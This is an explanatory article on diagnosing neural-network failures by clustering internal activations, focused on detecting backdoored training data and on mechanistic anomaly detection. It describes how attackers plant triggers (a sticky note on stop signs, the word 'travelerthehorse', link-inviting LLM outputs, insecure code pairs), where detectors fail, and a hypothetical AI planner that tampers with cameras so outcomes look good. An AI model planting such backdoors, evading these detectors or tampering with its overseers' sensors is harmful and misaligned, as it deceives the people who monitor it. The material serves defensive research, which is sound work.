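# Grouping AI model failures by internal activity to find their separate causes

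## How one failure can have several internal causes

Grouping failures by internal activity is a way of diagnosing neural networks. An investigator collects inputs on which a model fails, records some of the numbers the network computes for each one, and groups the inputs with similar records. If this works, each group has its own cause and needs its own repair. Researchers have tried it on poisoned training data, image classifiers, language models that state falsehoods, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training.

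A model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. In an invented example, a language model answers questions such as "How many days after 03/04/2025 is 04/05/2025?" The prompt specifies day-first dates, so the correct answer is 31, the number of days from 3 April to 4 May. The model gets 100 such questions wrong. On 60 of them, it swaps the day and the month. In the question above, it would count from 4 March to 5 April and answer 32. On the other 40, it reads the dates correctly but subtracts incorrectly. If it gave April 31 days, for instance, it would also answer 32. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell the two errors apart, even though spelling out the months would fix only the 60 date-reading errors.

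A surface failure, such as "answered 32 instead of 31", is described only by its input and output. The mechanism is the chain of internal computation that produces the output, and an investigator identifies it by altering parts of the chain and seeing which changes affect the output. A signature is the list of internal measurements that represents one input when a program sorts inputs into groups, or clusters. The approach depends on inputs with similar signatures sharing a mechanism. They may not, because mechanisms are causal, while many signatures only record the network's activity.

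The same failure can have different internal causes. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are language models that act over many steps through software tools. An agent that delivers no report may have got stuck on a hard computation, or it may have finished the computation but stopped before saving the file. Software testers similarly distinguish failures from the faults that cause them. One fault can make many test inputs fail, so, according to *CAFD* (2026), a test set that turns up many failures may still have found only a few faults.

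The date example also has a real counterpart. *DateLogicQA* (Bhatia, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 language models on 190 questions in seven date formats, and four annotators sorted the answers. The models got 57% right with dates like "1616, April 23" and 31% with a year and day number like "1616/113". The annotators had separate labels for a misread date with sound reasoning and for a correctly read date with faulty reasoning, and they agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80). But they worked from what the models wrote, and a bare "32" doesn't show whether the model misread the date or reasoned badly. The rubric, as worded, also gives a misread date its own label only when the model still reaches the right answer, so the 60 in the date example would go in the general category for incorrect responses.

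### What a signature records

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers at a given layer are its activations, and they are the simplest signature. A language model cuts text into short pieces called tokens and computes a separate list for every token at every layer, so the investigator has to choose which tokens and layers to examine. Just after the first date, the activations may well differ between runs where the model has interpreted "03/04" as March and runs where it has interpreted it as April. They will also differ with the question's topic, language and length. The activations alone don't show which of these differences the later layers use.

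A heatmap scores each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image, by how much it contributed to the output. Such a score is an attribution. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, describe a common way to compute it, layer-wise relevance propagation. The network runs forward as usual while a program stores the activations. The program then works backward from the output, sharing out each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it until it reaches the input. A heatmap locates what mattered and leaves out how the network used it. In the date example the digits of both dates would probably light up in all 100 failures, which is no help. (The same procedure also yields relevance scores for internal layers, and these can carry more.)

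Feature profiles come from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network with one hidden layer that is wider than the list of activations it takes in. It is trained to rebuild the activations while keeping nearly all of its hidden units at zero. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) briefly explains that a network can store more features than it has dimensions as long as only a few are active at once. The autoencoder is meant to separate these features, and the profile of an input is the list of features active on it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) records only whether each feature is present and compares inputs by Jaccard similarity, the number of features two inputs share divided by the number that either has. If one failure activates features 1, 4 and 7 and another activates 1, 4 and 9, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. A person can often read such a profile and may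 find a recognizable feature in it, such as "month name". However, the profile omits whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and an active feature need not affect the answer.

Gradients come closer to showing cause and effect. A gradient gives the rate at which the output would change with a small change to an internal number, either an activation or one of the model's weights. Two failures with similar gradients respond to the same small changes, but they may respond differently to large ones. For example, a component can be saturated, so that changing it slightly has no effect but removing it would change the answer. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, citing earlier work, that gradient-based scores also vary considerably from input to input.

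The most elaborate signatures use circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process it at each token. An edge joins two nodes when the output of one feeds into the other. A circuit is a subgraph sufficient to reproduce a behavior. The signature of an input is its list of edge scores. This list has about ten thousand scores for the small model GPT-2 and about a million for Llama-3.1-8B.

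To score a component or an edge directly, researchers use activation patching, which takes three runs of the model:

1. A clean run on the original prompt, storing all the activations.
2. A corrupt run on an altered prompt that lacks the information the task needs.
3. A patched run, which repeats one of these with a single activation swapped in from the other.

If patching part of a model changes the output, that part mattered. Putting a value from the corrupt run into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. Patching a million edges one at a time is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from gradients. EAP-IG makes the estimates more reliable by using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a path between the two inputs.

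Researchers judge the resulting circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the full model's behavior survives when they ablate (knock out) everything outside the circuit. Rai and colleagues compute it as (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)), where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, measured with only the circuit intact (C), the full model intact (G), or everything ablated (∅). If m is 4.2 for the circuit, 5 for the full model and 1 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 3.2/4, or 0.8, which is a common target. The circuit's edges show which components communicated but not what information they passed, so a misread date and a correctly read one could travel along the same edges.

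### From signatures to groups

In most of the methods, the investigator collects failures, computes a signature for each, shrinks the signatures to a manageable length, and clusters them. The investigator then looks at what the failures in each cluster have in common and intervenes on the model to see whether the clusters respond differently. Many studies stop before the intervention.

Rai and colleagues provide a current example of grouping inputs by internal activity. For each input, they find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution and record whether each edge is in that set. They reduce each record to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, then cluster the results with k-means. They call the clusters hypotheses about mechanisms and then test them.

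Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Keeping the first few directions preserves as much of the variation as possible, but the largest variation may have nothing to do with the failure. If the 100 date questions vary mostly in length, the first direction will mostly reflect length, and discarding the later directions may remove a weak trace of the misreading.

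K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. It starts with that many centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. For example, the points on a line might be 0, 1, 9 and 10, with starting centers at 0 and 1. In the first round, the first cluster contains only 0 and the second contains 1, 9 and 10, so the second center moves to 6.67. The point 1 is now nearer to the first center and joins its cluster. The centers settle at 0.5 and 9.5, with clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10}.

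Hierarchical clustering starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. On the same four points, it first joins 0 with 1 and 9 with 10, since the points in each pair are only 1 apart, and then joins the two pairs across a much wider gap. The investigator decides where to cut the resulting tree, and the obvious place here is at that wide gap. Some studies instead use DBSCAN or its relative HDBSCAN, density-based methods that group points in crowded regions and label isolated points as noise.

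Investigators often use the silhouette score to judge a clustering or choose the number of clusters. For each point, a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1. If the points 0, 1, 9 and 10 are clustered as {0, 1} and {9, 10}, the point 0 has a = 1 and b = 9.5, the average of 9 and 10, so its score is (9.5 − 1)/9.5 = 0.89. The point 1 scores (8.5 − 1)/8.5 = 0.88. By symmetry, 10 scores the same as 0 and 9 the same as 1, so the mean is 0.89, which is very high. With the bad clustering {0, 9} and {1, 10}, the point 0 would have a = 9 and b = 5.5, for a score of −0.39.

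The silhouette score measures only how compact and well separated the clusters are. If the four numbers reflected prompt length, the clusters would be just as tight and the score would still be 0.89, but the groups would be short questions and long questions.

Inspecting the images in a cluster has a similar limit, since it shows engineers only what the inputs share. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) uses a method called HUDD to cluster heatmaps of misclassified images. To save labor, it assumes that engineers look at only five images per cluster, which came to between 1.49% and 22.84% of all the failing images in its case studies. Attaoui and colleagues, who compared 99 combinations of features, dimensionality reduction and clustering for this purpose, define a root cause as characteristics of the images that lead to failure,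 such as a child seat with a bag in it. Knowing these characteristics is enough to decide which images to collect for retraining, but it doesn't show what the network computes when it processes an image with the bag.

Evidence about mechanism comes from intervening on the activations. In the date example, one could rerun each question with the months spelled out, save the activations over the dates, and patch them into the failing run. If one cluster's answers change to 31 and the other's stay at 32, the clusters differ in a way that affects the output.

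### Grouping without looking inside

Grouping failures by their text, or by which models fail, takes much less work than grouping them by internal activity, and it works on models whose internals are private. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, say that embeddings of the prompt alone (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together) group failures by topic and mix different error mechanisms within a task. They give this as a reason for their design, not as an experimental result, but it is plausible. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a related finding. When documents were sorted along a chosen aspect, ordinary text embeddings followed the subject matter and missed the groupings that feature profiles found.

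ProbeLLM addresses this by having a language model describe how each answer differs from the correct one, embedding that description together with the prompt, and clustering the embeddings with HDBSCAN. This must help with many errors, but it would not separate the date questions, because the description would be "answered 32 instead of 31" in both cases. HDBSCAN also left between 32% and 51% of the discovered cases unclustered, as noise, in the five models for which Huang and colleagues give the figure.

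ProbeAgent adds a test of whether a mistake recurs on similar tasks. A language model explains each failed run, naming the mistake, the condition that triggered it and what would have corrected it. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the condition but change the subject, data or file format, and runs the same agent on them. If the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of three or more siblings, Huang and colleagues count it as a behavior of the agent rather than a quirk of one task. They derived 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar alternatives, which is good evidence that the descriptions fit and distinguish similar errors. But the siblings vary only the task, not the computation behind the mistake, so two mechanisms with the same trigger would pass the test as one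 behavior.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. It represents each task by the results of 18 models, plus a text embedding with a small weight. Clustering the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four frontier models failed gave 25 clusters, most of which span several benchmarks. The silhouette score is only 0.119. To support the clustering, Saban reran it, which gave 0.140, and then shuffled each model's results across tasks 1,000 times. The shuffled data averaged −0.085 and never reached the real score. This test is easy to pass because Saban kept the cluster labels fitted to the real data, and those labels would fit shuffled data badly even if the original had no real clusters.

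A bigger problem is that many of the rows may not reflect the models' abilities. By Saban's counts, 836 of the 1,253 tasks are universal failures, and 453 of those come from MBPP, a set of mostly basic Python problems. Twelve of the 18 models had no MBPP results, so Saban filled in each model's average, which made the 453 rows nearly identical. It is also hard to believe that frontier models all fail 453 out of 500 basic problems, and a fault in the grading seems more likely. That fault would be another cause of the same surface failure, and a row of passes and fails cannot distinguish it from a real lack of ability.

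### False splits and false merges

A grouping can go wrong by dividing one mechanism between two clusters (a false split) or by putting two mechanisms in one cluster (a false merge). A false split might separate the 60 misread dates into 35 written with slashes and 25 written with hyphens, even though the model swaps day and month in the same way in both. A false merge might put all 60 misread dates in a cluster with 10 of the bad subtractions.

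A false split leads someone to look for two repairs when one would be enough, and it makes the count of causes too high. The error in the count matters when the count is itself the result, as in *CAFD*, which uses clusters of failing inputs to estimate how many distinct faults a network has. A false merge is easier to overlook. Spelling out the months would fix 60 of the 70 failures in the mixed cluster, or 86%, and someone could easily dismiss the other 10 as noise.

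Both errors can happen in practice. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task and found that circuits with different edges performed the same computation, so sorting by edges alone could separate failures that have the same cause. Rai and colleagues have evidence that a model can use several mechanisms for a single task, which a single circuit for the whole task would merge.

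The date example assumes a 60 to 40 split, so anyone can check whether a clustering is correct. With real failures, researchers don't know the correct grouping unless they deliberately introduce one of the causes.

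## Separating backdoored training examples by their activations

In backdoor experiments, the cause of the model's failures is known because the experimenter plants it. An attacker who can add examples to the training set, but doesn't control the training itself, puts a small pattern, the trigger, on some of them and gives them a wrong label. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which the attacker adds an image of a sticky note to photographs of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. A network trained on this data classifies ordinary traffic signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a note on it for a speed limit. The altered examples are called the poison, stop signs are the source class and speed limits are the target class.

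The speed-limit class now contains both real speed-limit signs and poisoned images of stop signs. Chen and colleagues assume that the network detects the features of speed-limit signs in the real ones, and the features of a stop sign together with the trigger in the poisoned ones. They expect this difference to show in the activations of the last hidden layer. The assumption that poisoned and clean examples have separable activations is called latent separability. Experimenters can test it directly because they know which examples they poisoned.

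### Clustering the last layer

The method, activation clustering, has five steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the trained network and store the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Split the activations by label, so that each class gets its own clustering.
4. Reduce each example's activations to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another.
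5. Run k-means with two clusters on each class.

Chen and colleagues found that independent components worked better than principal components, and that 6 or 14 independent components worked about as well as 10. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the last hidden layer alone gave better detection than combining more layers. They suggest that early layers represent low-level features, which mostly add noise.

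K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide if one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests. In the most thorough, exclusionary reclassification, the defender removes a cluster from the training set, trains a new network on the rest and uses it to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number that keep their original label, and p the number that go to the most common other class. The cluster counts as legitimate if l/p is above a threshold, normally 1, and as poison if it is below.

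Suppose a cluster contains 150 images labeled as speed limits. The new network classifies 3 of them as speed limits, 140 as stop signs and 7 as something else. The ratio is 3/140, or about 0.02, so the cluster is poison. The new network was trained without the poison, so it never learned to connect the sticky note with speed limits, and it recognizes most of the images as stop signs. For a cluster of real speed-limit signs, the counts might be 140 and 7, for a ratio of 20.

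The other two tests don't require a second network. One compares the sizes of the clusters. If the defender believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class, any cluster with less than 20% of the examples is suspect. The other uses the silhouette score, because two clusters should fit a poisoned class well and a clean class badly. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no clean data to compare with.

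A person can also inspect the clusters. For images, Chen and colleagues average all the pictures in a cluster or tile them into a mosaic. The mosaic of poisoned images labeled as speed limit signs shows stop signs with notes on them. For text, they list each cluster's main topics. They poisoned a set of movie reviews by adding the word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labeling them negative. The smaller cluster of reviews labeled negative had 479 members, and its top words included "good", "fun" and the trigger.

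### Results with known poison

On MNIST, with 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, while clustering the raw images sorted only 58.6% correctly. This control shows that the network's processing, and not just the look of the images, separates poisoned examples from clean ones. But accuracy can mislead here, because a program that flagged nothing would be right about 90% of the time. The F1 score is more informative. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that are flagged). Activation clustering had an F1 of 99.96%, and raw clustering had 15.8%. With 33% of the data poisoned, raw clustering's F1 was 86.4%, so part of activation clustering's advantage depends on how rare the poison is.

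The method made no errors on the traffic signs, with 15% or 33% poison, or on the movie reviews, with 10%. Chen and colleagues then applied the three tests to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. The results had these ranges:

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusionary reclassification (l/p) | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
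| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only exclusionary reclassification separates poisoned classes from clean ones by a wide margin. Seven of the ten poisoned classes had silhouette scores of at least 0.15, but one digit class scored 0.10 and the warning signs scored 0.09. Chen and colleagues write that a class consistently scored higher with poison than without, yet the warning signs scored 0.09 in both cases. The size test also barely distinguishes the warning signs from clean classes, because their poison cluster held 29% of the examples and the smaller cluster in two clean digit classes held 30%.

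Exclusionary reclassification is also the only one of the three methods that provides much evidence about causes, because it removes examples from the training data and checks how the retrained network classifies them. If the retrained network no longer gives them their original label, the first network did so because similar examples were in its training data. This traces the cause to the data but doesn't show what the network computes. The method could also flag a correctly labeled but unusual subgroup as backdoored. For example, a network trained without any 7s that have a bar through them might well mistake one for another digit.

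In a harder set of experiments, Chen and colleagues tested whether k-means would pick up natural variety within a class instead of the poison, and whether it would divide poison that came from several source classes. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Activation clustering still sorted 99.9% of the examples correctly. It also sorted every example in the warning-sign class correctly, even though that class covers many different signs and its poison came from both stop signs and speed limit signs.

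In these tests, the method put all the poison into one cluster. This separated it from the clean data, but with only two clusters the method couldn't also separate the sources. Whether this is a false merge depends on the repair. One cluster is enough for deleting the poison. But Chen and colleagues also propose a faster repair, in which the defender gives the poison its source label and continues training. On MNIST, this took 14 passes through the relabeled examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. The repair cut the error from between 31% and 35% to at most 1.6%, depending on the class. A defender who gave the whole mixed cluster one source label would mislabel many of the digits in it.

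Chen and colleagues' explanation for the separation also limits what we can infer from a cluster. In a plot of the merged class, the poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lie close to ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s overlap much more, probably because the network wasn't trained to distinguish them. So the last layer separates the groups the network was trained to distinguish, and a poisoned 4 stands out at least partly because it still looks like a 4. The clustering detects this side effect of the mislabeling but doesn't isolate the path from the trigger to the output. It might work much less well if the poisoned examples came from the target class itself.

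*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), by Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry, relies on the same assumption but ranks examples instead of clustering them. For each class, the method finds the direction along which the activations vary most and scores every example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the highest scorers and retrains the network. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of 10 classes. As few as 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify more than 90% of the test images with the trigger. Removing the highest scorers and retraining brought that rate to within 1% of a clean network's. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021), the method removes a quota of examples from each class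 without first checking whether there is any poison.

### Where the separation weakens

Less conspicuous triggers leave weaker traces in the activations. Guo and colleagues describe work by Xiang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 in which the trigger was a single pixel and the activations of poisoned and clean images did not separate well. Xiang's group replaced k-means with a Gaussian mixture model, which can fit overlapping clusters and choose how many there are. They then blurred the images in each cluster and classified them again. Blurring removes a one-pixel trigger, so the model now put most of the poisoned images in their true class. This method detected at least 96% of the poisoned images and kept more than 99% of the clean ones. Blurring is a good test of whether the trigger causes the error because it leaves most of the image intact, but it wouldn't work on a large trigger. Guo and colleagues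 also report weak separation for triggers that work only on images from one source class.

The last hidden layer does not always separate poisoned examples best. *FLARE* (2024) plots the activations of 2,000 training images at several depths. In one attack, a visible patch shifts each class to the next label, and the poisoned images separate clearly in shallow and middle layers but less so in deeper ones. In another, the trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, and most layers show no obvious separation. Chen and colleagues shifted the labels of their digits in the same way as the first attack and found the last layer sufficient, so the best layer seems to depend on the network, the data and the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to choose the layer.

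Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) argue in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoored network gives poisoned and clean examples the same label by bringing them to similar activations, which is nearly the opposite of Chen's premise. They therefore compare examples by the direction of the gradient of the label's score with respect to the activations. These directions are more spread out in a poisoned class than in a clean one, and within a poisoned class, the poisoned and clean examples form separate groups. Unlike activation clustering, the method needs a few trusted images from each class.

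Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, tested activation clustering against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with discouraging results. In the first attack, 1.5% of the training images carried a trigger and a wrong label. A network trained on this data classified 19.9% of triggered test images correctly, and a new network trained after activation clustering had cleaned the data classified 19.7% correctly. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, accuracy was 12.9% with or without the defense. Activation clustering did somewhat better when the poisoned images had kept their correct labels, raising accuracy from 75.6% to 82.8% in one test and from 41.9% to 51.1% in another, but in most tests accuracy was still well below the roughly 87% these networks reached on clean images.

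A shortage of poisoned images doesn't explain the first result. The poisoned images were 1.5% of 50,000, or 750. If they all had the same label, they would make up about 13% of the images with that label, which is in the range where Chen and colleagues succeeded. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 86.6% before the defense to 86.8% after, so the defense may have removed very little. If so, the step that judges the clusters could be at fault as much as k-means.

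*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports an even worse result for a system that recognizes spoken commands. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poisoned recordings and 24% of the clean ones. Discarding recordings at random would have removed more of the poisoned ones for the same loss of clean data. The spectral method removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones, yet the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time because the model could learn it from the poisoned recordings that remained.

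Most of the attacks in these failures weren't designed to defeat clustering. An attacker who creates the poisoned examples with the defense in mind can remove the separation altogether.

### Backdoors and ordinary features

Some backdoors exist in models whose training data was never poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 normally trained models and found 315 working triggers in them. One patch, covering about 1% of the image, made an image classifier assign 94% of a 50,000-image test set to a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to movie reviews reversed a sentiment model's classification of 90% of them.

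Tao and colleagues then applied activation clustering to sets of test images, some entirely clean and some with triggered images mixed in. The silhouette scores of the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. They explain that these triggers work through features the network learned from normal data, so their activations look normal. The last layers may well be doing the same computation whether an object or a patch sets it off, with the difference in earlier layers. In that case, a signature taken from the last layer would miss the difference however well the clustering worked.

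Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that nothing in the data itself distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature. In one of their examples, an attacker pastes hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. The labels are unchanged and still correct, and cats in hats are at least plausible, but the trained network becomes more likely to answer "cat" when it sees a hat on something else. In another example, nobody alters the training data, yet adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball" because of how the pictures in that class happen to look.

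In both cases some training examples share a feature, the network learns to rely on it, and anyone who adds the feature to an image can change the answer. The same is true of a planted trigger. It is an attack because of the attacker's intention, which the training set doesn't record. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume latent separability, while other defenses assume, for instance, that the trigger is small. It seems right that a defender would also want to know about the tennis ball, whoever is responsible for it. A cluster is then at best evidence that the network relies on a different feature for some examples, and someone still has to decide whether that feature is legitimate.

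They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the network's average margin in favor of the given label, on examples with the feature, when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from one more such example. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when k goes from 10 to 11, the strength at 10 is 0.3. A backdoor trigger must be strong at some k, because it has little effect when no training example contains it and a large effect when all the poisoned examples are present.

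This definition has the same logic as exclusionary reclassification, since both change the training data and look at what happens to the output. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated strengths by training 100,000 networks for each attack, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. Removing the examples their method ranked highest raised accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in all eight attacks. The assumption initially failed in one case. With 5% of the data poisoned, half the training set already contained so many triggered images that adding one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training each network on 30% of the data solved the problem. This method provides better evidence than a cluster does, but training a large language model 100,000 times would be impractical for almost anyone.

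### Language models

A language model that writes free text has no fixed set of classes, so a defender can't split its training examples by label before clustering and has to cluster them all together, despite their variety of topic and style. Simple backdoors still leave visible traces in the activations. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) plots the final-layer activations of the last input token and finds that prompts with a trigger form clusters well away from normal prompts. The activations for different backdoors also converge in this layer, whatever their triggers and outputs. As with Chen and colleagues' digits, final-layer activations are more useful for detecting unusual examples than for identifying their cause.

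In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested CUBE, a descendant of activation clustering that groups hidden activations with HDBSCAN. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on four question-answering data sets with 10% poison, using four kinds of trigger. CUBE caught at least 98% of the poison in all 16 tests, and the backdoor never worked afterward. But its F1 scores were only 31% to 71%, which at that recall means that 19% to 55% of the examples it removed were poisoned. On data with no poison, it kept 73% of the examples on average and 57% in the worst case. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with k-means, which always finds two clusters. HDBSCAN finds groups in clean data too if the data is varied.

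Clustering also depends on poisoned examples being a minority. When more than half the examples were poisoned, CUBE and a method that clusters gradients both had an average F1 of 50% or less. Zhao and colleagues instead score each example separately. They compute how the output layer's weights would have to change to fit that example, and measure how evenly the change spreads over different directions. It spreads more evenly for poisoned examples. The method caught all the poisoned examples in every test, and when there were none, it kept 97% of the data.

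One reason to be careful with these numbers is that every poisoned answer in the experiments ended with the same invitation to click on a link. Zhao and colleagues say that this ending dominates the gradient pattern. A search for repeated phrases would probably have found that ending too. The signature may therefore reflect the unusual output, which is the surface failure, more than the route from trigger to output.

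Poison without a trigger or an odd-looking output is much harder to find. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) used training pairs, each made up of a description of a programming task and code that performs it. The poisoned pairs keep the description but replace secure code with insecure code that does the same job. With 20% of the pairs poisoned, activation clustering reached an F1 of at most 0.40 on three code-writing models, and spectral signatures reached at most 0.34. Flagging every pair would have scored 0.33. On clean data, one version of activation clustering wrongly flagged 61% of the pairs and another only 1%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of dimensionality reduction and clustering methods.

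The spectral method, at least, had little chance of detecting the backdoored examples, because Improta took its signatures from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description, and the attack leaves the description unchanged. A scanner that searches the code for known security flaws, without looking inside any model, reached 0.70.

Results from 2026 on other detectors follow a similar pattern. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors that use activations do very well on a simple trigger but little better than chance in a harder setting. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes triggers as still difficult to detect when they change from input to input or consist of a general feature instead of fixed words. Activation clustering is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. It is still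 a reasonable first check for a fixed trigger with mislabeled examples, as long as the defender follows it with exclusionary reclassification or another test that changes the data or the input.

It also requires the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. *ToxScreen* (2026) argues that earlier defenses assume too much knowledge, and that a realistic defender can't count on having matched clean and poisoned examples or a clean copy of the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead scores groups of prompts for signs of hidden behavior. For one planted backdoor, involving Harry Potter, it divides the test prompts into 518 groups of ten, and the relevant group scores about 5.9 standard deviations above the mean. The score becomes noticeable within the first few dozen steps of training the backdoor, when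 the backdoor still activates on many prompts that lack the trigger. Because the prompts are grouped in advance, the activations are only needed to identify the unusual group, but someone has to include prompts on the right subject.

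## Flagging outputs produced for unusual internal reasons

Someone without the training data can often collect inputs on which the model behaves well for known reasons. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses these trusted inputs as a reference. It flags a new input if the model seems to reach its output in a different way than it does on the trusted inputs, even when the output looks normal. Activation clustering has no such reference and can only compare suspect examples with one another.

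The idea came from a problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe. The paper describes a hypothetical model that predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted pictures look good. Some actions would give good pictures only because they tamper with the cameras.

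ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, written by Paul Christiano in November 2022, proposes a way to catch such cases. Suppose a model predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted examples nobody tampers with the diamond, so the model predicts a picture of it because it will be there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the model may predict the same picture, but the usual explanation no longer applies. The plan is to find the explanation for the model's predictions on the trusted examples and check whether it still covers each new prediction.

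In Christiano's notation, f(x) is a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will look safe, and E[f] is the average of f over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that make f vary on the trusted set. This differs from detecting unusual inputs, because a model may process an unusual input in its usual way or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

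### When two outputs have the same reason

Christiano suggests testing detectors on outputs that a language model could produce through either of two mechanisms. For example, a character in a story may get a factual question wrong because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model expects the character not to know it. Given many examples of the first kind, a detector should flag an example of the second.

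Flagging these outputs in general requires a definition of when two outputs have the same reason. A behavior usually has several reasons, and even a carefully built trusted set may contain a few cases produced for bad reasons. Christiano's rule assumes that such cases make up at most a small share ε of the trusted set. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases could be the full list of good reasons. A new input is suspect if at least one such set doesn't explain the model's output on it.

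Suppose the diamond looks safe in the trusted cases because nobody tried to steal it (70%), because the guards stopped a thief (29.5%) or because someone tampered with the cameras (0.5%). The investigator doesn't know which of these reasons is bad, but sets ε at 1%. The first two reasons cover 99.5% of the cases, so tampering might be bad, and the rule flags any new case of it. It doesn't flag a case where the guards stopped a thief, because the other reasons cover only 70.5%. But if the behavior had 200 harmless reasons that covered 0.5% each, the investigator could leave out any one of them, and the rule would flag every input. Christiano describes the same problem with a billion reasons, and would avoid it by making ε small enough or by having the AI choose plans that rely on the usual mix of reasons.

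There may also be mechanisms that nobody can tell apart efficiently. The closest case in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes if aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n, for a randomly chosen a below n. Every prime passes. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a, but by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 (one less than each factor) all divide 560. Better tests separate such numbers from primes, but Christiano sees no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to one of them. He gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

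ARC has not solved either problem. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies a further difficulty, finding specific enough explanations, as the likely main technical risk. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview by an ARC researcher, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda. According to the overview, this work has mostly been set aside for now, and nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

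### Measuring distance from normal

Experimenters get around the missing definition by using a signature. They record the signatures of the trusted inputs and treat an unusual signature as a sign of an unusual reason. The simplest score is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the mean of the trusted activations at one layer and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together, then the distance of a new activation x is

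d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

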